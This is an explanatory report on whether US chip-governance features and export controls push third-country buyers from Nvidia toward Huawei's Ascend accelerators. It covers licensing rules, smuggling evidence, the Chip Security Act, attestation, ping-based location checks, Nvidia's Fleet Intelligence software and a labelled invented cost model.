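# Huawei Ascend against Western AI chips with governance features in third-country markets

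## The chips, the two suppliers and the buyers in between

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the accelerators sold worldwide, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may buy the best ones. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, makes rival accelerators under the name Ascend. Third countries are all countries other than the United States and China that buy AI chips from either side. Proposals in Washington would require American chips abroad to report their location, and Nvidia already offers monitoring software that can do this. Chipmakers and some officials object that such requirements will push foreign buyers towards Huawei.

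### Why buyers order whole systems

AI models consist largely of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times, and an accelerator does many of these calculations at once. The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first sold for video games. Data centres use accelerators for training, which means adjusting a model on large amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests.

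Chips differ widely in speed, so a simple count can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, measures them in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. One of Google's newer accelerators has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can fall short of these specifications.

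*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) explains that training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips, while a decade ago a handful of GPUs was enough. At that scale, performance depends heavily on how quickly the chips exchange results and how well the software divides the work. Nvidia puts 72 chips in one rack and wires them so that any chip can reach any other at full speed. Huawei, whose individual chips are weaker, plans to join 8,192 of them in a system it calls a SuperPoD, with faster links between nearby chips than between distant ones.

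The buyer therefore orders chips, network links and software as a package. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a survey of Nvidia's competitors by the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the price of one of Nvidia's top GPUs at about $30,000. At that price, the chips in a 72-chip rack cost about $2.2 million, not including servers, networking or a building. Power is another constraint, as Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically draws about twice as much as the chips inside it. Because choosing a supplier means committing a site, an electricity connection and years of software work, few buyers will want to switch suppliers later.

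### Who supplies the world outside China

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 60% to about 90%, depending on what one counts. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates of around 80% of the world market for high-end data-centre chips. Huxiu gives about 90% of the market for accelerators. The low figure, three-fifths, comes from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) and refers to all AI computing power. The most likely reason for the gap is that Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and have kept most of them for their own data centres. Those chips add to the world's computing power, but until recently outside buyers could not order them.

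For a buyer in a third country, 80% is probably the best starting point, but it may well be too low because it is a world average that includes China, where Nvidia is much weaker. The market researcher IDC put Nvidia at 34% of China's accelerator market in the first half of 2026 and Huawei at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei has had little presence outside China. When Epoch AI (2026) worked out who owns the world's AI chips, it assigned every Ascend to Chinese customers because it had no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. That was in April 2026, and Huawei has since stepped up its efforts abroad.

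Much of Nvidia's hold on the market comes from its software. Its CUDA platform supplies ready-made code for common AI tasks, so engineers don't have to write complex functions from scratch. As Koh points out, a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, and switching to another maker's hardware is a nuisance even when that hardware is cheaper or faster. Nvidia has also secured advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates its chips, and releases a new design almost every year.

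Nvidia's American rivals are gaining some ground. AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, had begun to win over Nvidia customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. Google has started selling its accelerators, called TPUs, to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of TPUs shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But US export controls also apply to advanced chips from AMD and Google, so switching from one American supplier to another does not free a buyer from those controls, though buying from Huawei might.

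Third-country buyers are a small part of this market, though much of the dispute about them concerns what they will buy in future. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That leaves less than a quarter for everyone else, including other American firms such as CoreWeave and xAI. The estimate is based on who owns the chips, not where they are, and some of the American companies' chips are in data centres abroad.

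### Why Huawei wants customers abroad

Huawei has ample demand at home. Its Ascend chips are central to Beijing's effort to build an AI industry that does not depend on American technology (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) attributes the forecast to orders from Chinese technology firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei's output is also limited, and Somala and Bye estimate that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia.

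Huawei wants to sell Ascend chips overseas partly because it aims to compete with Nvidia worldwide as well as replace it in China, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes. It also has reason to enter foreign markets early. In July 2025, a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives described Huawei offering a few thousand older Ascend chips at a time to potential customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the company wanted to give foreign markets a taste of its technology while it worked to raise production. None of the offers had produced a final deal by then. Customers whose engineers have learned to write for Ascend will find it hard to switch, as Nvidia's customers do with CUDA, and Huawei can ship larger volumes later.

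Huawei can also rent out computing time instead of selling hardware. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), Huawei's cloud division opened a service running on the Ascend 950, its newest accelerator, to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after the launch in China. A foreign company can now try Ascend without importing chips or building a data centre.

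### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls. An export licence is its permission for a particular sale. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin families, to China because of their potential military use. Sales to third countries are more complicated, since whether they need a licence can depend on where the chip is going, who owns the buyer and whom the buyer serves.

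Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. BIS (2026) restated this rule in guidance dated 31 May 2026. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that an exporter therefore cannot rule out the licence requirement just because the recipient is in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia.

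A chip's destination can also trigger the licence requirement. Chips bound for the Gulf states have needed US licences since 2023, according to the Bloomberg report. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the destination licence that a Malaysian competitor would need for the same chips.

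A licence often carries conditions, which are duties that BIS places on the buyer in return for approval, such as filing regular reports or admitting inspectors to the site. Some US officials quoted anonymously by Bloomberg saw Nvidia's dominance as leverage for stricter security conditions on data centres abroad. Others in the administration wanted sales to move quickly, before Huawei could establish itself.

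The main worry is diversion, in which someone buys a chip lawfully in a third country and then moves it to a place where US law forbids it to go, above all China. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the existence of diversion "indisputable" but adds that nobody knows its exact volume. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though this evidence is circumstantial because a mismatch in customs records cannot show what was shipped. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that works from public records, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China.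 Koh reports that American authorities have been looking into whether the company helped to get around US export controls.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them over the internet. Epoch AI excludes such arrangements from its smuggling estimates, noting that US controls generally permitted them at the time. The November 2026 rule narrowed this access by placing a separate licence requirement on data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

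### Governance features

A governance feature is a function of a chip or its software that lets someone other than the operator check where the chip is, what state it is in or how it is used. The most disputed is location verification, which would let a regulator or third party confirm that a chip is still in the country or at the site where it is supposed to be.

Governance features differ from licence conditions, though much of the argument about Huawei conflates them. An official who visits a data centre and counts the racks is enforcing a licence condition, and could do the same if the chips had no special functions. A chip uses a governance feature when it answers a signal from a distant server so that the server can estimate how far away the chip is. A licence condition can require a governance feature, as when BIS grants a licence on condition that the buyer keeps location reporting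 switched on. But a buyer might accept inspectors and object to the software, or the other way round.

### The buyers

Many third-country purchases are part of what governments call sovereign AI, the effort to have AI computing and data under national control. The customers vary widely, and the largest are AI companies backed by state investment funds. These companies need a supplier that can deliver in bulk, and their orders are large enough to involve their governments in talks with Washington. Deals struck in the Gulf in 2025, for example, covered well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years.

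A government ministry or agency usually wants far fewer chips, often for sensitive work. For example, HTX, the technology agency for Singapore's police and other home-affairs services, trains AI on Nvidia hardware. Such an agency probably cares more than most buyers about who can see into its machines, whether American or Chinese.

Commercial buyers have other concerns. A neocloud, which mainly rents out AI chips, unlike the largest general cloud providers, has to stock what its tenants want, and tenants with years of CUDA code want Nvidia. If some of those tenants are Chinese, the November 2026 rule also threatens part of its income. A telecoms operator may use computing in-house and also rent it out alongside its main business. Singapore's Singtel uses Nvidia chips, but many operators elsewhere have bought network equipment from Huawei for years, so an Ascend system would come from a familiar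 supplier.

Any of these buyers might turn to Huawei for reasons unrelated to governance features. Ascend might be cheaper, a US licence might take too long, or Washington might block the sale. Nvidia loses a sale because of the features only if the buyer is pivotal, that is, would choose Nvidia if its chips lacked the features but Huawei if they had them. Would a state fund's AI company, a ministry, a neocloud or a telecoms operator really take Huawei's chips to avoid the features on Nvidia's?

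## The argument that restrictions hand the market to Huawei

The warning that foreign buyers will turn to Huawei covers three claims. The first is that if Washington will not let Nvidia supply a country, Huawei will. The second is that a buyer who waits months for a US licence may order elsewhere. The third, about governance features, is narrower. It is that a buyer who can get Nvidia's chips on time will turn them down because of the information they would report.

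The claim that export limits push buyers to Huawei needs different evidence from the claim that governance features do. If a country buys Ascend because Washington capped its imports of Nvidia chips, that does not show whether it objects to location reporting. Most of the best-known statements about losing the market concern refused or delayed exports. The argument about governance features became prominent only with the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025.

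### Nvidia and the White House on blocked sales

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has mostly argued for sales to China itself. In a 2025 earnings call, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition, he said, "only strengthens them abroad". He reasons that Chinese firms cut off from Nvidia will buy from domestic rivals, which can then use the money and experience to build chips that compete with Nvidia's everywhere. This argument concerns third-country buyers only indirectly and doesn't address governance features. Nvidia also stands to earn a great deal if Washington accepts it.

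Huang made the same case to Congress in a House interview on 1 December 2026, shortly after returning to the job he had resigned in November. In written remarks for the interview, he said that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China" and argued that restricting Nvidia in China gives Huawei an opening. He said under oath that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the index of his testimony in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

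Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. That principle covers foreign buyers, but he did not mention Huawei or suggest that monitoring puts customers off. He cited Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, as evidence of the company's efforts against smuggling, and Nvidia had introduced its own tracking requirement the month before. This is only weak evidence that tracking costs Nvidia nothing, because Huang had little reason to complain about tracking in front of senators who suspected him of tolerating smuggling.

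An earlier dispute over chip exports to third countries concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule exempted 18 close allies, kept existing bans on countries such as China and Russia, and capped the number of AI chips that all other countries could import (Goldman 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*). The caps applied to Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, though governments could negotiate higher ones. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rules "misguided" and said they would weaken America's competitiveness.

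Finkle was objecting to a quota. A Polish cloud company that reached its country's cap would have had to look elsewhere for chips, even if it didn't mind monitoring. When the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, the Commerce Department's explanation also concerned access. It said the rule had demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI at the time, defended the decision by arguing that countries unable to buy American technology would buy Chinese technology instead, and that the share of the world running on American chips and models would show who had won the AI race. When critics raised smuggling, he replied that buyers would be easy to check, because the server racks stand eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and someone could visit a data centre and count them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025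 warned that failing to meet foreign demand would send countries to America's rivals, but it also recommended using location verification on advanced chips. The plan evidently treated the feature as compatible with the export drive.

### The Chip Security Act and the feature version

The Chip Security Act would require companies to use some mechanism to detect the diversion of exported AI chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the House version, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members to support the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a text on 26 March 2026, and by November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.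 The department could choose the mechanism, such as location signals from the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site. If it chose audits, the Act could take effect without adding a governance feature to any chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents chip companies including Nvidia and AMD, opposes the Chip Security Act. In September 2025 it had also written to congressional leaders against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips. The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, a short text from the association's president, John Neuffer, on 3 March 2026, calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and says that rushing them into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Neuffer did not name any customer who had lost that trust, or mention Huawei or China.

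Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade group, did raise this risk. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, written shortly before the committee's vote, he argued that a tracking mandate would create an impression of growing US government control over American technology and lead foreign customers to doubt its privacy and reliability. Chinese companies, he wrote, "would market their products as tracking-free". Flynn also worried about the bill's language on "workload verification", which would mean reporting what tasks a chip is running. Reporting tasks would be far more intrusive than reporting which country the chip is in.

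Flynn concedes that companies may have sound commercial reasons for verifying location, describes foreign worries about American technology as unfounded, and assumes that the American products perform better. His remaining claim is that buyers would give up better machines because of how a US mandate looks. His evidence is that some governments are replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning some of it from official use, and that Chinese telecoms companies are selling sensitive systems to US partners. These examples suggest that American firms can lose business because of distrust, but none involves a buyer who turned down an AI chip because of a governance feature.

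TechNet, which also lobbies for technology companies, bases its objection on data sovereignty, meaning a state's control over data within its borders. Foreign governments might regard remote checks as giving Washington an ongoing view of their infrastructure, even if no user data left the country. They might respond by restricting American equipment or requiring locally controlled alternatives, and Chinese firms already present themselves as free of comparable demands. But TechNet acknowledges that security concerns about Chinese technology remain high. A government that objects to American monitoring may also object to Chinese monitoring, and may well buy from neither.

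There are signs of the sales pitch that Flynn predicts, though not from Huawei's sales staff. In August 2025, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) was already telling foreign audiences that the Act might overextend state power. It also warned that attackers could use tracking mechanisms against the systems they are supposed to protect.

### Replies from Congress and research institutes

Supporters of the Act dispute the idea that tracking reduces sales, since in their view it makes officials willing to approve them. Senator Tom Cotton and a fellow sponsor wrote to the Commerce Secretary in March 2026 that new methods against diversion would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets", according to Cotton's office (2026). The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a fuller version of the argument. If chips can help reveal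 smuggling, Washington can make its controls more flexible, and partner countries could receive larger shipments with less paperwork.

That is plausible for countries where diversion is Washington's main worry. Lawmakers have hesitated over wider sales abroad because they fear that Chinese-owned subsidiaries will pass chips on to China (NBC News, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, 2026). But the committee's text would not require BIS to approve anything faster in exchange for tracking, so a buyer could accept the feature and still face the same wait. Some of the Act's business supporters also have a stake in it. GeoComply, which told NBC that better location verification would be a win for American security and industry, sells location-checking services. The trade groups on the other side represent companies that would have to pay for the mechanisms.

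Other critics question whether market share should decide the matter. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants Nvidia to succeed but says American companies should never endanger national security by giving Chinese firms their most advanced chips (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*, 2026). Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says exporters need confidence that their chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In his opening statement at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking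 Committee*, 2026). For these lawmakers, a sale in Malaysia may strengthen China even if Nvidia makes it instead of Huawei.

Research institutes that favour the Act have likewise concentrated on smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) presents the bill as a response to growing evidence of diversion, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls it a measured response. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also treats diversion as proof that traditional export controls have limits. All of this could be right and Nvidia could still lose customers because of the Act. Rebutting the feature claim requires showing that few buyers would leave, which evidence of smuggling cannot do.

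### Five premises

In full, the claim that governance features hand the market to Huawei needs five premises:

1. The features place a real burden on buyers.
2. Huawei can supply an acceptable substitute.
3. Buyers can take that substitute despite American pressure.
4. Enough buyers switch because of the features, and not for other reasons.
5. The lost sales do lasting harm to the United States.

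The argument fails if any one of these five premises is false, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is reasonable on its own. For illustration, if each had an 80% chance of being true and the chances were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The true figure could be higher because the premises are connected: a better Ascend chip would make switching more likely and the loss more serious.

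It is easier to argue that blocked sales help Huawei than that governance features do. When Washington blocks a sale, the buyer has no American chip to compare with Huawei's, so nobody needs to show that a feature was burdensome or that it tipped the decision.

Trade groups have said much more about the burden on buyers and the prospect that they will leave than about whether Huawei, which makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, could supply those who left.

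### When a feature changes the choice

A simple model helps to separate the causes. For each supplier, the buyer works out:

net value = value − price − feature burden − licence delay − legal risk

Each term is a dollar amount over the life of the system. Value covers what the chips can do, including how well they run the buyer's existing software. Feature burden includes staff time, security risk, and what the buyer would pay to keep a foreign government from seeing its equipment. Licence delay is the income or work lost while waiting for a licence. Legal risk is the expected cost of penalties or of losing access to other American technology. The buyer chooses the supplier with the higher net value.

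Take a telecoms operator that wants to run AI services for its own customers. All the figures below are invented.

| $ million (invented) | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 200 | 130 |
| Price | 100 | 60 |
| Licence delay | 10 | 0 |
| Legal risk | 0 | 15 |
| Net value before any feature burden | 90 | 55 |

Without governance features, the operator prefers Nvidia by $35 million. The features change its choice only if it considers them more than $35 million worse than Huawei's equivalent, a difference of over a third of the Nvidia system's price. Running some monitoring software would hardly cost that much. An operator that strongly objects to reporting to Washington might pay that much to avoid it, and some government buyers might refuse to report at any price. But the same buyers may fear Chinese access to their systems. If the operator would pay $20 million to avoid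 that access, Nvidia's lead without governance features grows to $55 million.

The pivotal buyers are therefore those for whom Nvidia's lead is positive but smaller than the extra burden of its features. Our operator would be pivotal if that burden were $40 million, but not if it were $5 million. Another buyer, with little existing Nvidia software and a good offer from Huawei, might prefer Nvidia by only $3 million, so even a modest burden would make it pivotal.

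Delay can produce the same outcome. If waiting for the licence costs the operator $50 million instead of $10 million, Nvidia's net value falls to $50 million and Huawei wins the sale even if Nvidia's chips have no governance features. If the chips did report their location, Nvidia's sales staff might sincerely blame the reporting instead of the delay. Features could also work in Nvidia's favour, as Cotton suggests. Suppose they cost the operator $5 million but lead BIS to approve the sale quickly, which cuts the cost of delay from $10 million to $2 million. Nvidia's net value then rises from $90 million to $93 million.

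In the model, a count of Huawei's sales could also easily overstate how many buyers the governance features drove away. If 100 buyers' preferences for Nvidia are spread evenly from minus $20 million to plus $80 million, 20 of them buy from Huawei with or without the features. A feature burden of $5 million moves five more, so Huawei has 25 customers, only five of whom switched because of the features.

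Buyers may also consider future rules. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and each chip to be checked before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A buyer who expects such a law within the life of its data centre will factor in part of that burden now, even if the current software imposes little.

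### The satellite precedent

Foreign rivals have advertised their freedom from US export rules before. In March 1999, the United States placed commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for munitions. Congress had ordered the move after an inquiry into the help that American satellite makers gave China following failed rocket launches. American manufacturers then needed munitions licences even for sales to friendly countries, and for many launches abroad they had to pay for Defense Department monitors. The European manufacturer Alcatel Space (later part of Thales Alenia Space) offered satellites without controlled American parts and promoted them as "ITAR-free".

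American manufacturers did lose ground. The Satellite Industry Association put their share of world satellite manufacturing revenue at a little over 60% before the change and about 40% a decade later. Aerospace lobbyists often cited a steeper fall in the American share of satellite exports, from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That comparison starts four years before the new rules took effect. It also relies on single years, which are a poor guide because the industry might receive only about 20 large orders in a year, so one contract can move market share by several points.

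Industry groups blamed ITAR, and licensing delays gave foreign customers a good reason to buy elsewhere. But much else changed at the same time. Building the large Iridium and Globalstar satellite-phone networks had raised American companies' revenue in the late 1990s, just before the rules changed. Both networks then went bankrupt, and the telecoms crash cut demand for new satellites. European manufacturers were also merging and improving their products. American companies probably lost some orders because of the export rules, but the market-share figures cannot show how many.

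Even the "ITAR-free" orders are an imperfect guide to how customers would respond to governance features. Indonesia's Indosat bought its Palapa-D satellite from Thales Alenia, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2009. Washington would not have let an American satellite use that rocket. Buying from Thales Alenia therefore gave Indosat a launch option that US policy had closed, so the case is closer to a customer getting around a US refusal than to one avoiding a reporting function.

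The "ITAR-free" label also proved unreliable. In 2013, the State Department settled with Aeroflex, an American electronics supplier whose controlled parts had ended up in satellites sold under that label. Buyers who thought they had escaped American jurisdiction were still partly subject to it.

In January 2013, Congress gave the president power to loosen the rules, and in November 2014 most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls. The US government had accepted that the munitions rules were too broad for trade with friendly countries, but it kept the ban that had started the dispute, on exporting satellites to China or launching them there.

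The satellite case gives the delay claim some support, and it shows that a rival can turn American controls into a selling point. It is a weaker guide to what buyers of AI chips will do. Satellite operators who left American suppliers could buy products of similar quality from European companies in allied countries. Buyers who choose Ascend would get a less capable chip, and Washington has issued a warning about using it.

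## What attestation and location features ask of a buyer

The first premise is that governance features place a real burden on buyers. The size of that burden depends on what information leaves the data centre, who receives it, and whether an outsider could use the feature to disable the chips. Public debate often conflates these questions, but they are easier to separate with an understanding of how the two main techniques, hardware attestation and location verification, work.

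### How a chip proves its identity

Hardware attestation depends on a secret number, called a private key, which the manufacturer places inside each chip and which never leaves it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate containing a matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can confirm that a signed message came from that chip, but only the chip can produce the signature. A check has four steps:

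1. A server called the verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
2. The chip measures its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, by computing a short digital fingerprint of the code.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the fingerprint with the approved value.

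If everything matches, the check confirms that a genuine chip is running known firmware and that the reply is fresh. It doesn't show where the chip is or what data it is processing.

Nvidia has built this check into Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia's launch post describes, a small program on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, get the monitoring without the attestation.

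Attestation is also useful to the buyer. Nvidia took the technology from its confidential computing products, which customers use to protect their data. A failed check can show an operator that someone has altered the firmware. A foreign ministry may still dislike having an American company as the verifier, but the company learns little more than that its product is running its own firmware.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

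Satellite navigation is of little use here because GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In the leading alternative, a server at a known location, called a landmark, pings the chip, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the response time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

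Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in a data centre in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. If the reply arrives within 3 ms, the chip is within about 300 km of the landmark. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. The 3 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it cannot show whether the chip is in Johor, in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island.

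Real networks are slower than the formula assumes because cables take indirect routes, and routers and the chip itself add delay. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. A chip 50 km from the landmark could answer in half a millisecond under ideal conditions but take 3 ms in practice. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, so someone has to follow it up.

The method also works less well close to China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a 3 ms reply to a landmark in the city would leave part of southern China within range. Excluding that area would require a reply in well under 2 ms. CSET puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and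 back. The checks cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and they cannot show who is using a chip, which matters because Chinese companies can rent chips remotely.

The imprecision of location checks makes them less intrusive for an honest buyer. A company with a US export licence has already told the US government where its chips are going, and a ping only roughly confirms that address. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described location software as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China, which a buyer could do without revealing the chips' exact location.

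Some methods may reveal even less. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one expert describes systems that regularly contact one another to confirm that they are still together. Outsiders would not learn where the systems are, but the checks would show if someone had removed a machine from the group and shipped it elsewhere. The drawback for a regulator is that someone could move the whole group at once undetected.

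### Five functions that people confuse

Location reporting and attestation reveal facts about a chip. Other governance features would reveal how a customer uses the chip, or let an outsider interfere with it.

| Function | What the buyer discloses | To whom | What control the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip's country or approximate position | The chipmaker, a third party or a regulator | The freedom to move or resell the chip unnoticed |
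| Hardware attestation | The chip's identity and firmware | Whoever runs the verifier | Little, unless someone makes a service depend on passing |
| Usage metering | When and how heavily the chip runs, and in stronger versions what kind of task | Whoever receives the records | Privacy about its work |
| Remote disabling ("kill switch") | Possibly nothing | Whoever holds the switch | The assurance that the chip will keep running |
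| Secret backdoor | Anything that the hidden access can reach | Its maker, and any attacker who finds it | Unknown, because the buyer never agreed to it |

A buyer could sensibly accept the attestation and location features and refuse the rest. A telecoms operator might not mind Nvidia knowing that its chips are in Jakarta, but a switch that could shut down its AI services during a dispute with the US government would be a serious risk.

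The confusion arises partly because some lawmakers have wanted more than one of these functions. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was preparing a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Later that month, eight lawmakers introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act, which dealt with location, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes. The bill did not include the start-up lock, but Foster now plans to propose a similar measure separately.

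A chipmaker or regulator can put pressure on a customer even without a kill switch. If a location check fails, Nvidia could withhold support or refuse the next order, and BIS could deny the next export licence. Installed chips would keep running, but the data centre would still need spare parts, software updates and eventually new hardware. Location reporting makes this pressure easier to apply by giving the supplier or regulator a reason to act.

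No amount of published information can rule out a secret backdoor, in Western chips or in Huawei's. A customer can read the code of a monitoring program, but that won't prove that nothing is hidden in the chip itself.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

When Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, the company described it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. To use it, a customer must still download the program, install it on each server and enter a token that links the server to an account.

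The program then streams readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. These cover each GPU's utilisation, temperature and power draw, along with memory and network performance, errors, and driver and firmware versions. Nvidia's *Usage* guide lists the machine details the program can read, including the operating system, network interfaces and a unique system number. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change.

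Nvidia says the program collects only data about the machines and their condition, but utilisation and power readings come fairly close to usage metering. Someone with a year of these readings could see how busy a data centre was and could probably tell when a large training run started and stopped. A neocloud's competitors would find that commercially useful, and it might have strategic value if the customer were a defence ministry. Nvidia also gathers anonymised fault data from all the machines in the program, which it plans to use to predict failures.

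The location function is less clear. Customers create the dashboard's "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and assign servers to them by hand. A zone is therefore a label the customer supplies, not a measurement like a timed ping. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* treated the zones as evidence that the software could detect where a chip was, which is a stronger claim than the guide supports. Better evidence comes from Nvidia, which confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, according to Newsroom America.

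Customers give up little control. The program is read-only, so it cannot change a server's settings. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia could not use it to switch off its GPUs even if it found them in China. Nvidia has published the code, and customers can inspect a sample of the output before sending any. They can disconnect a server from the service with a single command. At sites with no outside connection, they can save the readings to local files instead.

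Running the software also costs little. Nvidia charges nothing for the service, and the program should use less than 500 MB of memory and under 1% of the server's processor. Staff time is probably the main expense. Suppose the telecoms operator in the earlier invented example, which preferred Nvidia's system by $35 million, assigned two engineers to the software full-time for five years at $150,000 a year each. That would cost $1.5 million. The features would drive such a buyer to Huawei only if its dislike of disclosing the information, or its fear of what might follow, outweighed the remaining advantage of about $33.5 million.

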